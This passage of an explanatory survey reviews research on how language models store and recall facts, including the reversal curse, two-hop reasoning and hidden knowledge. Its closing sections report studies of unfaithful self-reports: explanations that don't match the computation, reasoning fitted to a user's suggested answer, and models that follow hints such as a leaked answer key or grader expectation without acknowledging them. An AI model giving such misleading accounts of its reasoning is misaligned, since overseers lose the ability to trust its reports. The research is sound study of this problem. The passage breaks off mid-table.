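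The invented celebrities satisfy this definition. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) notes that each description refers to only one person, so the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* can only be Uriah Hawthorne. Friendship is an even clearer case, because if A is a friend of B, then B is a friend of A, and the relation word doesn't change. In the 2026 study, Zhu and colleagues found the same gap between the two orders for such symmetric relations.

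The objection has more force for real parents and children. Mary Lee Pfeiffer might have several children, so Berglund and colleagues asked for any child and allowed ten attempts. People also rarely introduce Tom Cruise by starting with his mother. A model that predicts what people write may correctly give that order a low probability in running text, but it should still answer a direct question correctly.

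Zhu and colleagues also included facts about people's jobs, which appeared in training both as *A's job is chef* and as *chef is the job of A*. Accuracy on these facts was nearly identical in the two orders. But the texts came from a few templates, and the researchers didn't measure the gap between orders in any model with ordinary pretraining.

### Learning in context and learning in the weights

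Berglund and colleagues tested reversal in context one statement at a time. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made a fairer comparison by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the entire set of celebrity facts in its prompt. They also fine-tuned the model on the same facts without putting them in the prompt. They compared the probabilities the model assigned to the correct name and three wrong ones after a description.

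The model was almost always right when the facts were in context. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was near zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing. It always chose names that had come at the end of sentences in training, whatever the description was. So the model had failed to learn the reverse link, and it had also learned which names tend to follow descriptions, which pushed it towards wrong answers.

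Fine-tuning worked better when the facts were part of a larger body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues built one from real facts about animals and objects, replacing the real words with nonsense words so that the model couldn't already know the facts. After fine-tuning on it, the model reversed facts more often than chance. Related facts can also help the model find the answer. For example, a model that hasn't learned that eagles are a type of bird may still connect the two because both have wings. Putting the facts in context still worked better than fine-tuning.

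The difference makes sense given how models retrieve facts from a prompt. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' example, a model that reads *Tim loves tea* can use the word *tea* in a later question to retrieve *Tim*. The weights only make certain outputs more likely after certain inputs, and they contain no copy of the sentence for the model to search.

As training data grow, a model can get better at reversing a relation stated in its context but worse at working out inverse facts from memory. When Zhu and colleagues increased the number of training samples in a 2026 study, their models suddenly became able to complete *A is the father of B. B is the son of …* for people they had never read about, with accuracy above 95%. But accuracy on inverse facts that the models had to work out from memory fell below 5% at 200,000 samples. The most likely reason is that the models were too small to memorise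 so many names, since adding layers improved recall substantially.

### Latent learning

In a second paper, *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) treat the reversal curse as one case of a wider problem. Latent learning means learning information that is irrelevant to the current task but may be useful for a later one. The term comes from experiments with rats in the first half of the twentieth century. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze. When the researchers put them back hungry or thirsty, the rats hurried to the right place.

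The paper predicts when a language model trained on *Plato taught Aristotle* should succeed:

| Prompt | Prediction |
|---|---|
| *Plato taught Aristotle. Who did Plato teach?* | correct |
| *Who did Plato teach?* | correct |
| *Plato taught Aristotle. Who taught Aristotle?* | correct |
| *Who taught Aristotle?* | wrong |

A model that answers the first three prompts correctly has learned the fact and can reverse it when shown the statement. The last prompt tests whether the model can both recall and reverse the fact without seeing the statement.

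Lampinen and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on 20,000 artificial facts, along with the reversed versions of all but 200. The models could recall facts in the trained order and could reverse a fact given in the prompt. But even after training on nearly 20,000 reversed facts, they scored close to zero when they had to produce the 200 missing reversals from memory.

In a second task, which did not involve the order of two names, the models learned codebooks that each assign output symbols to 40 input symbols. Some of these assignments appeared in a codebook's definition but never in the examples of encoded text. The models could recite the full definition, but they could use these assignments to encode text only when the definition was in the prompt.

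The researchers then added the relevant training document to the prompt, along with some irrelevant ones, and the models did very well on both the missing reversals and the codebooks. They could now answer from text in the prompt, which models can handle, instead of recalling the fact from their weights. But Lampinen and colleagues selected the relevant document themselves, and a real search system would sometimes miss it. The models also needed practice in using such documents. Without training examples that contained both a fact and its reversal, accuracy was about 12% on the reversals, and a similar change reduced it to about 6% on the codebooks.

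### Training on both orders

The most direct remedy is to add training text in which B comes before A. In the lookup table, training on "B A" raises the missing score, the one for A in row B. Texts that reverse other facts change other rows, so they don't help, as the third group of invented celebrities showed.

Golovneva and colleagues avoid the work of writing new text for every fact by using each training text twice, once normally and once with its words in reverse order. In the reversed copy, they keep names and certain other phrases intact. The sentence about Daphne Barrington could become *"A Journey Through Time" of director the is Daphne Barrington*. This isn't grammatical English, but the name now follows the title. Reversing every word would have produced *Barrington Daphne*, and the model would have learned to give the name backwards. Models trained this way did far better on reversal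 tasks than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation, and better on standard tasks than ordinary models trained on the same amount of data.

Another approach, from Lampinen and colleagues' study of fine-tuning, puts the training documents in a model's context and has the model write the extra text by rephrasing them, reversing them and drawing conclusions from them. Fine-tuning on this text brought accuracy close to that of in-context learning on the invented celebrities, and above it on some other tasks. But somebody has to decide before training which kinds of inference the model should write out, which isn't necessary when documents are retrieved at the time of the question.

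### Adding facts that seem to contain no information

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, tried to overcome the curse without any training text in which B comes before A. They added statements such as *The name of Alice is Alice*, which they call an identity bridge. It isn't obvious why such statements should help a model identify Bob's wife.

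Their explanation is that many different weights fit the same training data, and gradient descent tends towards some of them. In their one-layer model, it favours the weight matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. This measure is low when the rows of a matrix resemble one another. A simplified table with two names, Alice (A) and Bob (B), illustrates the idea. The forward fact requires a score of 1 for B in row A, and r is the score for the reverse direction, about which the data contain nothing:

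| | Row A | Row B | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward fact only | 0, 1 | r, 0 | 1 + \|r\| |
| With identity statements | 1, 1 | r, 1 | √(4 + (1 − r)²) for r between 0 and 1 |

Without the identity statements, the norm is smallest at r = 0, so the model learns nothing about the reverse. With them, it is smallest at r = 1, when both rows are the same. The table leaves out the relation words, which the model needs to distinguish *the wife of Bob* from *the name of Bob*. Ma and colleagues' proof includes these words, with the vectors for *husband* and *wife* pointing in opposite directions. It shows that every candidate wife gets the same score with forward facts alone, and that the correct one scores highest when the identity statements are added.

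In practice, the remedy is less simple. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 100 randomly matched couples. With *The name of Alice is Alice*, the model never learned the reverse. It learned to copy instead, and answered that the wife of Bob is Bob about 60% of the time. The version that worked used three kinds of statement, here without their question-and-answer format:

- *The name of Alice's husband is Bob*, repeated six times
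- *The wife of Alice's husband is Alice*
- *The name of Bob is Bob*

The model learns that *Alice's husband* and *Bob* have the same name, and that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice. It can then apply the second fact to Bob. Accuracy on the reverse question rose from near zero to about 50%. None of the three statements puts Bob before Alice, but the one about the wife of Alice's husband shows that *wife* reverses *husband* for the same couple the model will be asked about, which is a larger hint than *The name of Alice is Alice*.

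Accuracy also fell as the names got longer, from nearly 100% when they were single-token numbers to about 10% when they were three tokens long. Many full names are longer than that, so the method isn't yet a general solution.

### Filling in blanks

Models that learn by filling in blanks mostly avoid the reversal curse. *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning* (2023) found that BERT is immune to it. BERT learns by restoring missing words from the words on either side. To complete *___ is the director of "A Journey Through Time"*, it has to predict the name from the title. If the title is blank instead, it has to predict the title from the name, so one sentence can train both directions. Masked diffusion models such as LLaDA learn in a similar way and write text by filling in blanks step by step. In the 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues, a diffusion model answered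 about equally well in both orders.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined which part of this training makes the difference. They compared ordinary next-token prediction with BERT's kind of training and with a method for left-to-right models. In that method, the model receives a copy of the sentence with a blank in it, followed by the complete sentence, and is trained to predict only the complete one. When it has to predict *Daphne Barrington* at the start of the second copy, it has already read the title in the first, just as a model given a prompt twice has already read all of it when it starts the second copy.

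Most of the facts in the training data appeared in both directions, and the test used facts that had appeared in only one. Accuracy on the reverse questions was as follows:

| Facts | Next-token prediction | BERT-style blanks | Left-to-right with blanks | Either method, A never blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | near 0% | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
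| Fictional celebrities | near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The two methods with blanks can be compared directly only on the artificial symbols, where the researchers trained models from scratch. For the other facts, they used BERT-Large for the first method and the much larger Gemma-3 4B for the second.

In the last column, Coda-Forno and colleagues still left relation words and B blank, but never A, the entity that the reverse question asks for. The BERT-style models could attend in both directions but got every reverse question wrong, so seeing both sides of a sentence is not enough. Training must also require the model to work out A from B at some point. The left-to-right model always had some success when A was sometimes left blank. With BERT-style training, leaving only A blank was unreliable, and the one variant that worked consistently left both A and B blank at times.

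### One stored fact or two

A model that answers in both directions may have stored a single fact that it can use either way, or stored each direction separately. To find out which, Coda-Forno and colleagues examined the states from which the model predicts the missing entity. For 20 facts, they measured the distance between the state for the forward question and the state for the reverse question. The two were far apart under both methods. In the BERT-style models, they were about as far apart as the states for unrelated facts.

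The forward and reverse states could still be related in a regular way. If the model had a general operation for reversing a fact, subtracting the reverse state from the forward one might give a similar vector for every fact. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish these vectors from the differences between the states of two separate facts. The probe did no better than chance on the left-to-right model when the two facts were unrelated, and on the BERT-style model it failed mainly when they were about the same entity. They conclude that both kinds of model store the two directions as separate entries.

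This evidence is only suggestive. The forward state has to produce B and the reverse state has to produce A, so they would differ somewhat even if both drew on a single stored fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues would still expect the two states to be closer to each other in that case than to the states for unrelated facts. They also acknowledge that a linear probe can't detect a more complicated operation. The drop to 0% when A is never blank is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on interpreting distances between hidden states.

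Training with blanks leaves another question open. A model that completes *___ is B* practises finding A when B is on its right. In the reverse question, *B is ___*, B is on the left, and the model may never have seen this arrangement for the fact in question. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, explain how the learning can carry over. In a model with one layer, the support that B at position j gives to A at the blank position i is

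α_ij · Y_AB

Y_AB is the strength of the stored link from B to A, and α_ij is the attention from the blank to B. In most current models, a word's position affects the attention but not the content that attention retrieves, so Y_AB is the same whether B comes before or after the blank. Jeon and colleagues prove that completing *___ is B* increases Y_AB. They also show, under certain assumptions, that a blank that attends strongly to B when B is on one side tends to do so when B is on the other.

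The theory predicts that the transfer should depend on how a model encodes position, and the researchers tested this with one-layer models. Each training sequence contained a lowercase letter somewhere before its capital, and the models had to recover the lowercase letter. The reverse test put the capital first. These are the results for sequences of ten tokens:

| Model | Trained order | Reverse order |
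|---|---|---|
| Blanks, position mixed into the content | 98.3% | 11.5% |
| Blanks, position affects only attention (RoPE) | 99.3% | 43.1% |
| Blanks, position affects only attention (ALiBi) | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Left-to-right prediction | 99.8% | 0.0% |

RoPE and ALiBi are two common ways of encoding relative position. RoPE changes the match between the blank and B in a way that depends on both words. ALiBi only adds a number that depends on their distance and direction, so the match itself is the same whether B comes before or after the blank. LLaDA, a full-sized model, behaved as the theory suggests. When Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned it on facts about parents and children stated in one order, the probability of the right answer in the other order also rose, though it remained lower than in the trained order.

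A shared link is consistent with the separate entries that Coda-Forno and colleagues describe. The model uses the same number, Y_AB, for the link from B to A in different word orders. The link from A to B has its own number, Y_BA, just as the lookup table has one cell for B after A and another for A after B. If A is never blank, training can strengthen Y_BA, but nothing in it pushes Y_AB up, so the reverse question fails.

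## Facts memorised in training that questions do not reach

A model can fail to answer a question about a memorised fact even when the question follows the order in which the model learned it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models that could recite a person's biography but could not answer a question about where that person worked. The models had stored the fact, in the sense that they could reproduce it, but could not extract it to answer the question.

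### Biographies learned by heart

This is hard to study in ordinary models, because a model that correctly says where Abraham Lincoln was born may have been trained on that same question. Allen-Zhu and Li avoided the problem by using biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography has six sentences, which give a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, always in that order. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park.

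They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on the biographies of all 100,000 people. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people, such as *Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?*, and tested them on the other half. The fine-tuning taught the models how to answer such questions, but they had to use what they had learned from the biographies to answer them about the other half.

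Given the preceding text of a biography, a model predicted the start of each fact with over 99% accuracy. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, it answered those questions almost perfectly but averaged only 9.7% on questions about the other half. A model with 682 million parameters, trained on every biography 1,350 times, also failed on the other half. The exception was birth dates, at 33%, which were the only facts that came directly after the name.

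Rewriting the biographies before training made a large difference:

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| Five, in different words but the same order | 41% |
| Five, in the same words but different orders | 70% |
| Five, in different words and different orders | 96.6% |

The second row shows that it isn't enough for the order to vary between people. The same person has to appear in several orders.

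Giving some people several biographies also helps the model answer questions about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each to the training data and fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies had not changed. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect.

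Including questions about half of the people in the original training data also worked. Accuracy on the other half reached 86.6% with a single biography each, so the timing of the questions matters as well as their content. But these models were trained on about four times as much question text as biography text.

### Why a fact has to be linked to the name

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out how early in a biography the model's hidden states reveal each fact. When the model had trained on one biography per person, the probes' accuracy at predicting the employer stayed around 2% through the birth date, city, university and major, then jumped to nearly 100% just before the employer's name. When it had trained on five varied biographies per person, probes could predict all six facts almost perfectly as soon as the model had read the person's name.

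The training objective explains the difference. In the single biography, the model learns Anya's employer by minimising

−log p(Meta | name, birth date, birth city, university, major)

It can do this by linking Meta to any combination of the earlier words that singles out this biography. "Born on October 2, 1996 and studied at MIT" will do as well as "Anya Briar Forger". But the question contains only her name, so it requires a high value of

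p(Meta | name, question)

If the weights link Meta to the birth date and the university, nothing in the question activates that link. The states at *Anya Briar Forger* don't contain the employer, and the answer states have no other text states to draw on. Fine-tuning on questions about other people can teach the model to read an employer from the states at a name, but that doesn't help when those states don't contain it. When the sentences come in different orders, the employer sometimes appears right after the name, and the name is the only clue that is always present, so training tends to link the employer directly to the name.

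A second kind of probe supports this account. Allen-Zhu and Li gave the models only a name and trained a classifier to predict the six facts. The classifier's accuracy closely matched the models' accuracy on questions across the different versions of the training data. Probes can mislead, but the explanation also predicts the exception for birth dates. It also fits a variant of the data in which the place of work always followed the employer. In that variant, the model predicted the place much better after reading the employer, because it had linked Menlo Park to Meta rather than to Anya.

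Training a model to fill in blanks mostly prevents the reversal curse, but it did not solve this problem. A BERT-like model could answer questions about majors, which are often single words, and about birth dates, whose parts are independent of each other, but it did badly on birth cities. Such a model can fill the blank in *___, WA* by using the state next to it, so training does little to link *Bellevue* to a person.

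### Two facts the model knows separately

A model can fail to answer a question even when it can recall every fact the answer requires. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (originally "The Two-Hop Curse"), Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models on facts about fictional characters, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models could answer *Who is Russ married to?* and *In which city was Hay born?* But when they had to answer *In which city was Russ's spouse born?* immediately, they did no better than chance. When they were allowed to write first that Russ's spouse is Hay, they usually got the city right.

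This differs from the failure with Anya's employer, where the model couldn't answer the simple question either. Here the models could recall both facts but failed to use the answer to one question, Hay, as the starting point for the next. The training data included 450 other pairs of facts with the combined question and its immediate answer, so the models had seen examples of the task. Balesni and colleagues could measure the probability of the correct city in two of the models, and in both it was no higher than the probability of a city from a random other question.

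The models did better in three other settings. They had some success when both facts were in the prompt. They also had some when both facts had appeared in the same training document, though there they may have learned to associate Russ with Showing directly, without combining the two facts. The third setting rules out such shortcuts by pairing a new fact with an old one. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that language. The model had learned about Scala in its original training, but never in connection with this person. Across many such questions it was right about 20% of the time. It knew more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, so it would have scored about 64% if it had combined them whenever it knew both.

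One possible cause is the order of the layers. A model that answers immediately passes through its layers once, so it must find Hay in an earlier layer than the one that stores Hay's birthplace. Balesni and colleagues trained the marriages into the lower layers and the birthplaces into higher ones, but the models still failed. The researchers suggest instead that the model learns *Hay* in a form that is suited to writing the word but doesn't work as the input for looking up another fact.

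Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested this idea by changing facts that models already knew. After learning that a person is now a citizen of Japan, a model can name the country but often can't name its head of state when asked about that person's country. Three fine-tuned models scored about 30% on 213 questions of this kind, compared with 51% to 54% on the corresponding questions about the original facts. Shi then replaced the hidden state at the end of *the country of citizenship of …* with the state the model has when it reads the new country's name in a neutral sentence. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy from 21–28% to about 55%, while inserting an unrelated entity gave at most 20%.

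Patching in the country supplies the result of the first step, so the experiment shows that the second step still works, not that the model had found the country itself. A change to the training is stronger evidence. Shi added a term that penalises the distance between two hidden states:

L = ‖h(description) − e(country)‖² / ‖e(country)‖²

Here h is the state at the end of a description such as *the country of citizenship of …*, and e is the original model's state when it reads the country's name. With this term, accuracy rose to between 62% and 71%, higher than for facts the models had learned earlier. But the models had already learned about the country and its head of state, so the result may not extend to Russ and Hay, where both facts are new.

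Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a related cause in small transformers trained from scratch. Their model could combine two facts only if the second had appeared in training as the second step of another question, not just by itself. When the model answers a simple question, the lower layers look up the answer and the upper layers convert it into a word. A two-step question requires the upper layers to look up a fact too, which simple facts never train them to do. Running the hidden states through the same layers a second time (looping) largely solved the problem, because the lower layers could then do both lookups. But in Zhang and Chen (2026), *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, a looped model's accuracy on new two-step questions rose and then declined, although it could still recall both facts.

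### Answers that rank first but never appear

A model that gives a wrong answer may still be able to tell that another answer is right. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge in terms of this ability. For a question q, they take every pair of a correct answer a and a plausible wrong answer ã, and count how often a scoring method S ranks the correct one higher:

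K = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, ã)) / (number of pairs)

K is one when every correct answer ranks above every wrong one. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, either for writing the answer or for replying "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. Internal scores can also use hidden states, and the one here comes from a probe that reads the model's hidden state after the question and a proposed answer. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a clearly higher K than any external score.

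One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma-2-9B gave *BMW* a probability of 76% and *Volvo* about 1%. The question had two correct and four wrong answers, which make eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The model's probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three of these pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true ranked five pairs correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

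Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama-3-8B.

They also sampled 1,000 answers to each question and, when the dataset's correct answer was not among them, added it by hand. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked this added answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it in any sample. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter test, which also required that no sampled answer was a rewording of the correct one and that the model gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

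The probe is unlikely to have succeeded by favouring answers to which the model assigns high probability. Its correct training examples were the model's own preferred answers, which should have biased the probe against answers the model never generates. But the probe reads a state computed after the correct answer was added to the input. Its success therefore shows that the model can recognise *Volvo Buses* as correct, but not that the hidden states contained the answer when the input was only the question.

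This limits how much the hidden knowledge can help in practice. Picking the probe's top-ranked answer raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the correct answer was always on the list, but a real system can't guarantee this because it isn't given the correct answer.

The gap may also shrink in larger models. In Villuri and colleagues' logic task, the probe's advantage over the model's own scores fell from 0.076 in a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 0.008 in one with 8 billion. That task doesn't involve recalling facts, though.

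### Larger models store more than they can recall

Calderon and colleagues measured storage and recall separately in 13 models. They counted a fact as stored if the model could complete it from the preceding source text. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four questions about it, two in the original order and two in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning the strongest models failed to recall 26% to 34%. Some of these failures come from the reverse questions, so the figures partly reflect the reversal curse.

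Larger models improved more at storing facts than at recalling them. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% to 23%, while the share stored but not recalled grew. In Gemini 3 Pro, a fact's rarity affected recall more than storage. The model had stored 94.5% of facts from little-read Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from popular ones. Of the facts it had stored, it could directly recall 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones.

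Newer models are better at combining facts from memory. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) used questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death (radon, because he died at 86). With no written reasoning, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-step questions correctly, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 4 and 60% for Gemini 3 Pro. There is a small chance that Gemini's figure is much too high, because Greenblatt could not completely rule out hidden reasoning. In *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026), three large open models combined two facts from memory only 37% to 64% of the time, though they knew each fact. They succeeded every time when the facts were in the prompt.

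### Rewriting and reasoning

Rewriting training documents has become common since the biography experiments. *Synthetic Mixed Training (2026)* combines artificial documents with artificial questions and answers, and suggests that the questions help a model learn to use what it has stored. In *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier (2026)*, rewriting good Portuguese text raised a 7-billion-parameter model's benchmark score by 3.4 points, compared with 0.5 for poor text. Rewriting slightly lowered performance on general knowledge, possibly because it distorted some facts.

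A small addition to the training data can also help with two-step questions. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge (2025)* adds identity statements for the connecting entity (*Hay is Hay*), like those used against the reversal curse. This allowed models to combine new facts, but only in artificial settings.

Reasoning before answering lets models recall many of the facts they have stored but can't recall directly. In Calderon and colleagues' study, it made 40% to 65% of such facts available in models designed to reason, compared with 5% to 20% of the facts they had not stored. The benefit is easy to explain for a two-step question, because writing *Hay* puts the name in the model's context. It's less obvious why reasoning helps a model recall a single fact, such as where Oasis first played.

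Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons why reasoning helps models recall facts. One is that extra tokens allow more computation. When they replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think." repeated many times, accuracy on a set of difficult factual questions rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, more repetition made the results worse.

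Related facts also help the model reach the right one. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings and got the answer right. It also answered correctly with reasoning turned off when the researchers put the list in the prompt with the tenth king left out. Meaningless text of the same length did not help.

A model can also recall these related facts incorrectly. Answers were right 41.4% of the time when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, and 26.4% when at least one was wrong. Part of this gap arises because hard questions lead to more errors in both the facts and the answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, report that reasoning models by default don't reason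 about facts as usefully as they can, and that reinforcement learning can improve this.

### What a failed question shows about a document

If a model can't say where Anya Briar Forger worked, it may never have learned her biography, or it may have learned it in a form that the question doesn't retrieve. Prompting the model with the biography up to the employer's name can show which is true. The prompt needs all the text before the name, because a model trained on only one wording of the biography may fail to continue even *Anya Briar Forger worked for*. If the model supplies the employer after the full text, and a similar model that never saw the biography does not, the first model has stored the fact.

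When a model wrongly answers a question that requires two facts, we can tell little about whether it knows either one until we ask about each separately. Reasoning or seeing multiple-choice options can also help a model recall a fact it didn't give when asked directly. But a correct answer obtained this way is weaker evidence that the model memorised the fact, since it may have inferred or guessed the answer.

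Failure on the source text is much better evidence that the model didn't learn the fact, although Calderon and colleagues' test may have missed some facts that models stored. A correct answer doesn't show that the model learned the fact from a particular document, because it could have seen the same fact elsewhere. *LUMOS (2026)* points out that studies of what models know rarely check what the models saw in training. Allen-Zhu and Li could check this because they wrote every biography themselves.

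## Models' explanations of how they reached an answer

People often ask a model how it reached an answer. The reply is a self-report, a statement about the model's own knowledge, reasoning or internal state. A self-report about reasoning differs from an answer about Anya's employer or the contents of Box 1 because neither the prompt nor any training document states how the model reached its answer. That computation took place in the model's hidden states as it produced the answer.

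### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic, can add 36 and 59 without written working. Anthropic researchers traced the features involved, and *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other works out its last digit.

In the estimating path, features for numbers of roughly the right size activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates another for sums near 92. In the last-digit path, features for numbers that end in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. This feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table and activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the model answers *95*.

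When the researchers asked the model how it got this answer, it said that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens to get 9. This is a correct way to add the numbers, but it isn't a faithful explanation, because it doesn't describe the computation that produced the answer. The tracing method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, so it might have missed a carrying step, but the reply still leaves out both of the paths that the researchers found.

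They also tested whether the table-like feature affects the output. The feature is active when the model completes the year in certain journal citations. For example, volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960 must date from 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

Anthropic suggests that the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people have written, but has to learn to do arithmetic in its head without such examples. The two skills correspond to different terms in the training loss:

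−log p(95 | 36 + 59 =)

−log p(explanation | 36 + 59 = 95, and a question about how)

The first term is small whenever the model produces 95, however it computes it. The second is small when the model predicts what a person would write, and people write about carrying the 1. Neither term measures whether the explanation matches the model's hidden states. The hidden states from the addition are still available when the model writes its explanation, but this kind of training doesn't reward the model for using them.

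People's explanations aren't always accurate either. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites 1977 experiments by Nisbett and Wilson in which participants were confident but wrong about what had caused their choices.

Unlike an explanation given afterwards, a chain of thought is written before the answer, so the answer can depend on it. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude was asked for the square root of 0.64, and its features showed that it took the square root of 64, as it had written in its steps. In another, a user asked it to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and suggested that the result was 4. Claude can't compute such a cosine internally. It divided 4 by 5 and wrote down 0.8 as though it had calculated the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested result, the written steps changed to match.

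### Hints that change the answer but go unmentioned

Researchers can look for this kind of reasoning without access to a model's internals. For example, a model might answer C to a multiple-choice question, but answer B when researchers add a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model's written reasoning never mentions the professor, it has left out something that changed the answer.

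Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that the cues changed models' answers without appearing in their chains of thought (recounted in Young 2026, *Lie to Me*). In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

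Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models that had 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 exam questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. A hint counted as influential only if the model switched to that option. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model's reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of 10,276 cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and depended little on model size.

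Young also used a second method, which counted certain phrases as acknowledgment and passed only the remaining cases to a panel of three models. The two methods disagree a good deal:

| Hint | Changed answers | Acknowledged, Claude as judge | Acknowledged, phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
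| A tag in the prompt gives this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The definition matters for the professor row because models nearly always mentioned the professor, but the judge had to decide whether their reasoning depended on the hint. A model that mentions the professor's view but then gives other reasons for choosing the same option has not acknowledged the hint's influence.

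The wording of the hints matters too. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, and the judging and possibly the model version also differed. A figure of 25% or 75% therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model. Some answers may also have changed by chance, since each model answered each question only once without a hint. The sixth hint, which only reordered the options, produced 186 changes. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain most of the changes in any row, though it could explain a sizable part of the 650 in the first.

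Models mention hints far less often in the answers users see than in the reasoning before them. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint and searched the reasoning and the answer for words related to it. The words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both in 32.4%, only in the answer in 0.5% and in neither in 11.8%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93.0% of its reasoning and in none of its answers.

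Leaving the hint out of a short final answer isn't necessarily misleading, because the prompt asked only for one option. The word search is also crude. It counted words such as *source* and *evaluation*, which can appear in reasoning unrelated to the hint, and it missed paraphrases. The 11.8% is only a rough estimate of how often a hint changed the answer without any mention of it in the text.

### Asking the model directly

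A model that doesn't volunteer the reason for its answer might still give it when asked. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested this by planting a reason in the model's chain of thought. They asked for lists that almost always include Einstein, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. At the start of the reasoning, they inserted a sentence saying the model should avoid Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. The model then continued as if it had written the sentence itself. In another version, they inserted an extreme reason, that Einstein was human and the model hated humans.

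Without the planted sentence, the expected item appeared in more than 99% of lists. After the lists, Hao and colleagues asked why the model hadn't mentioned it, and counted how often the reply gave the planted reason as the model's own:

| Model | Item still listed, plausible reason | Reason disclosed | Item still listed, extreme reason | Reason disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.6% | 35.3% | 26.4% | 5.1% |
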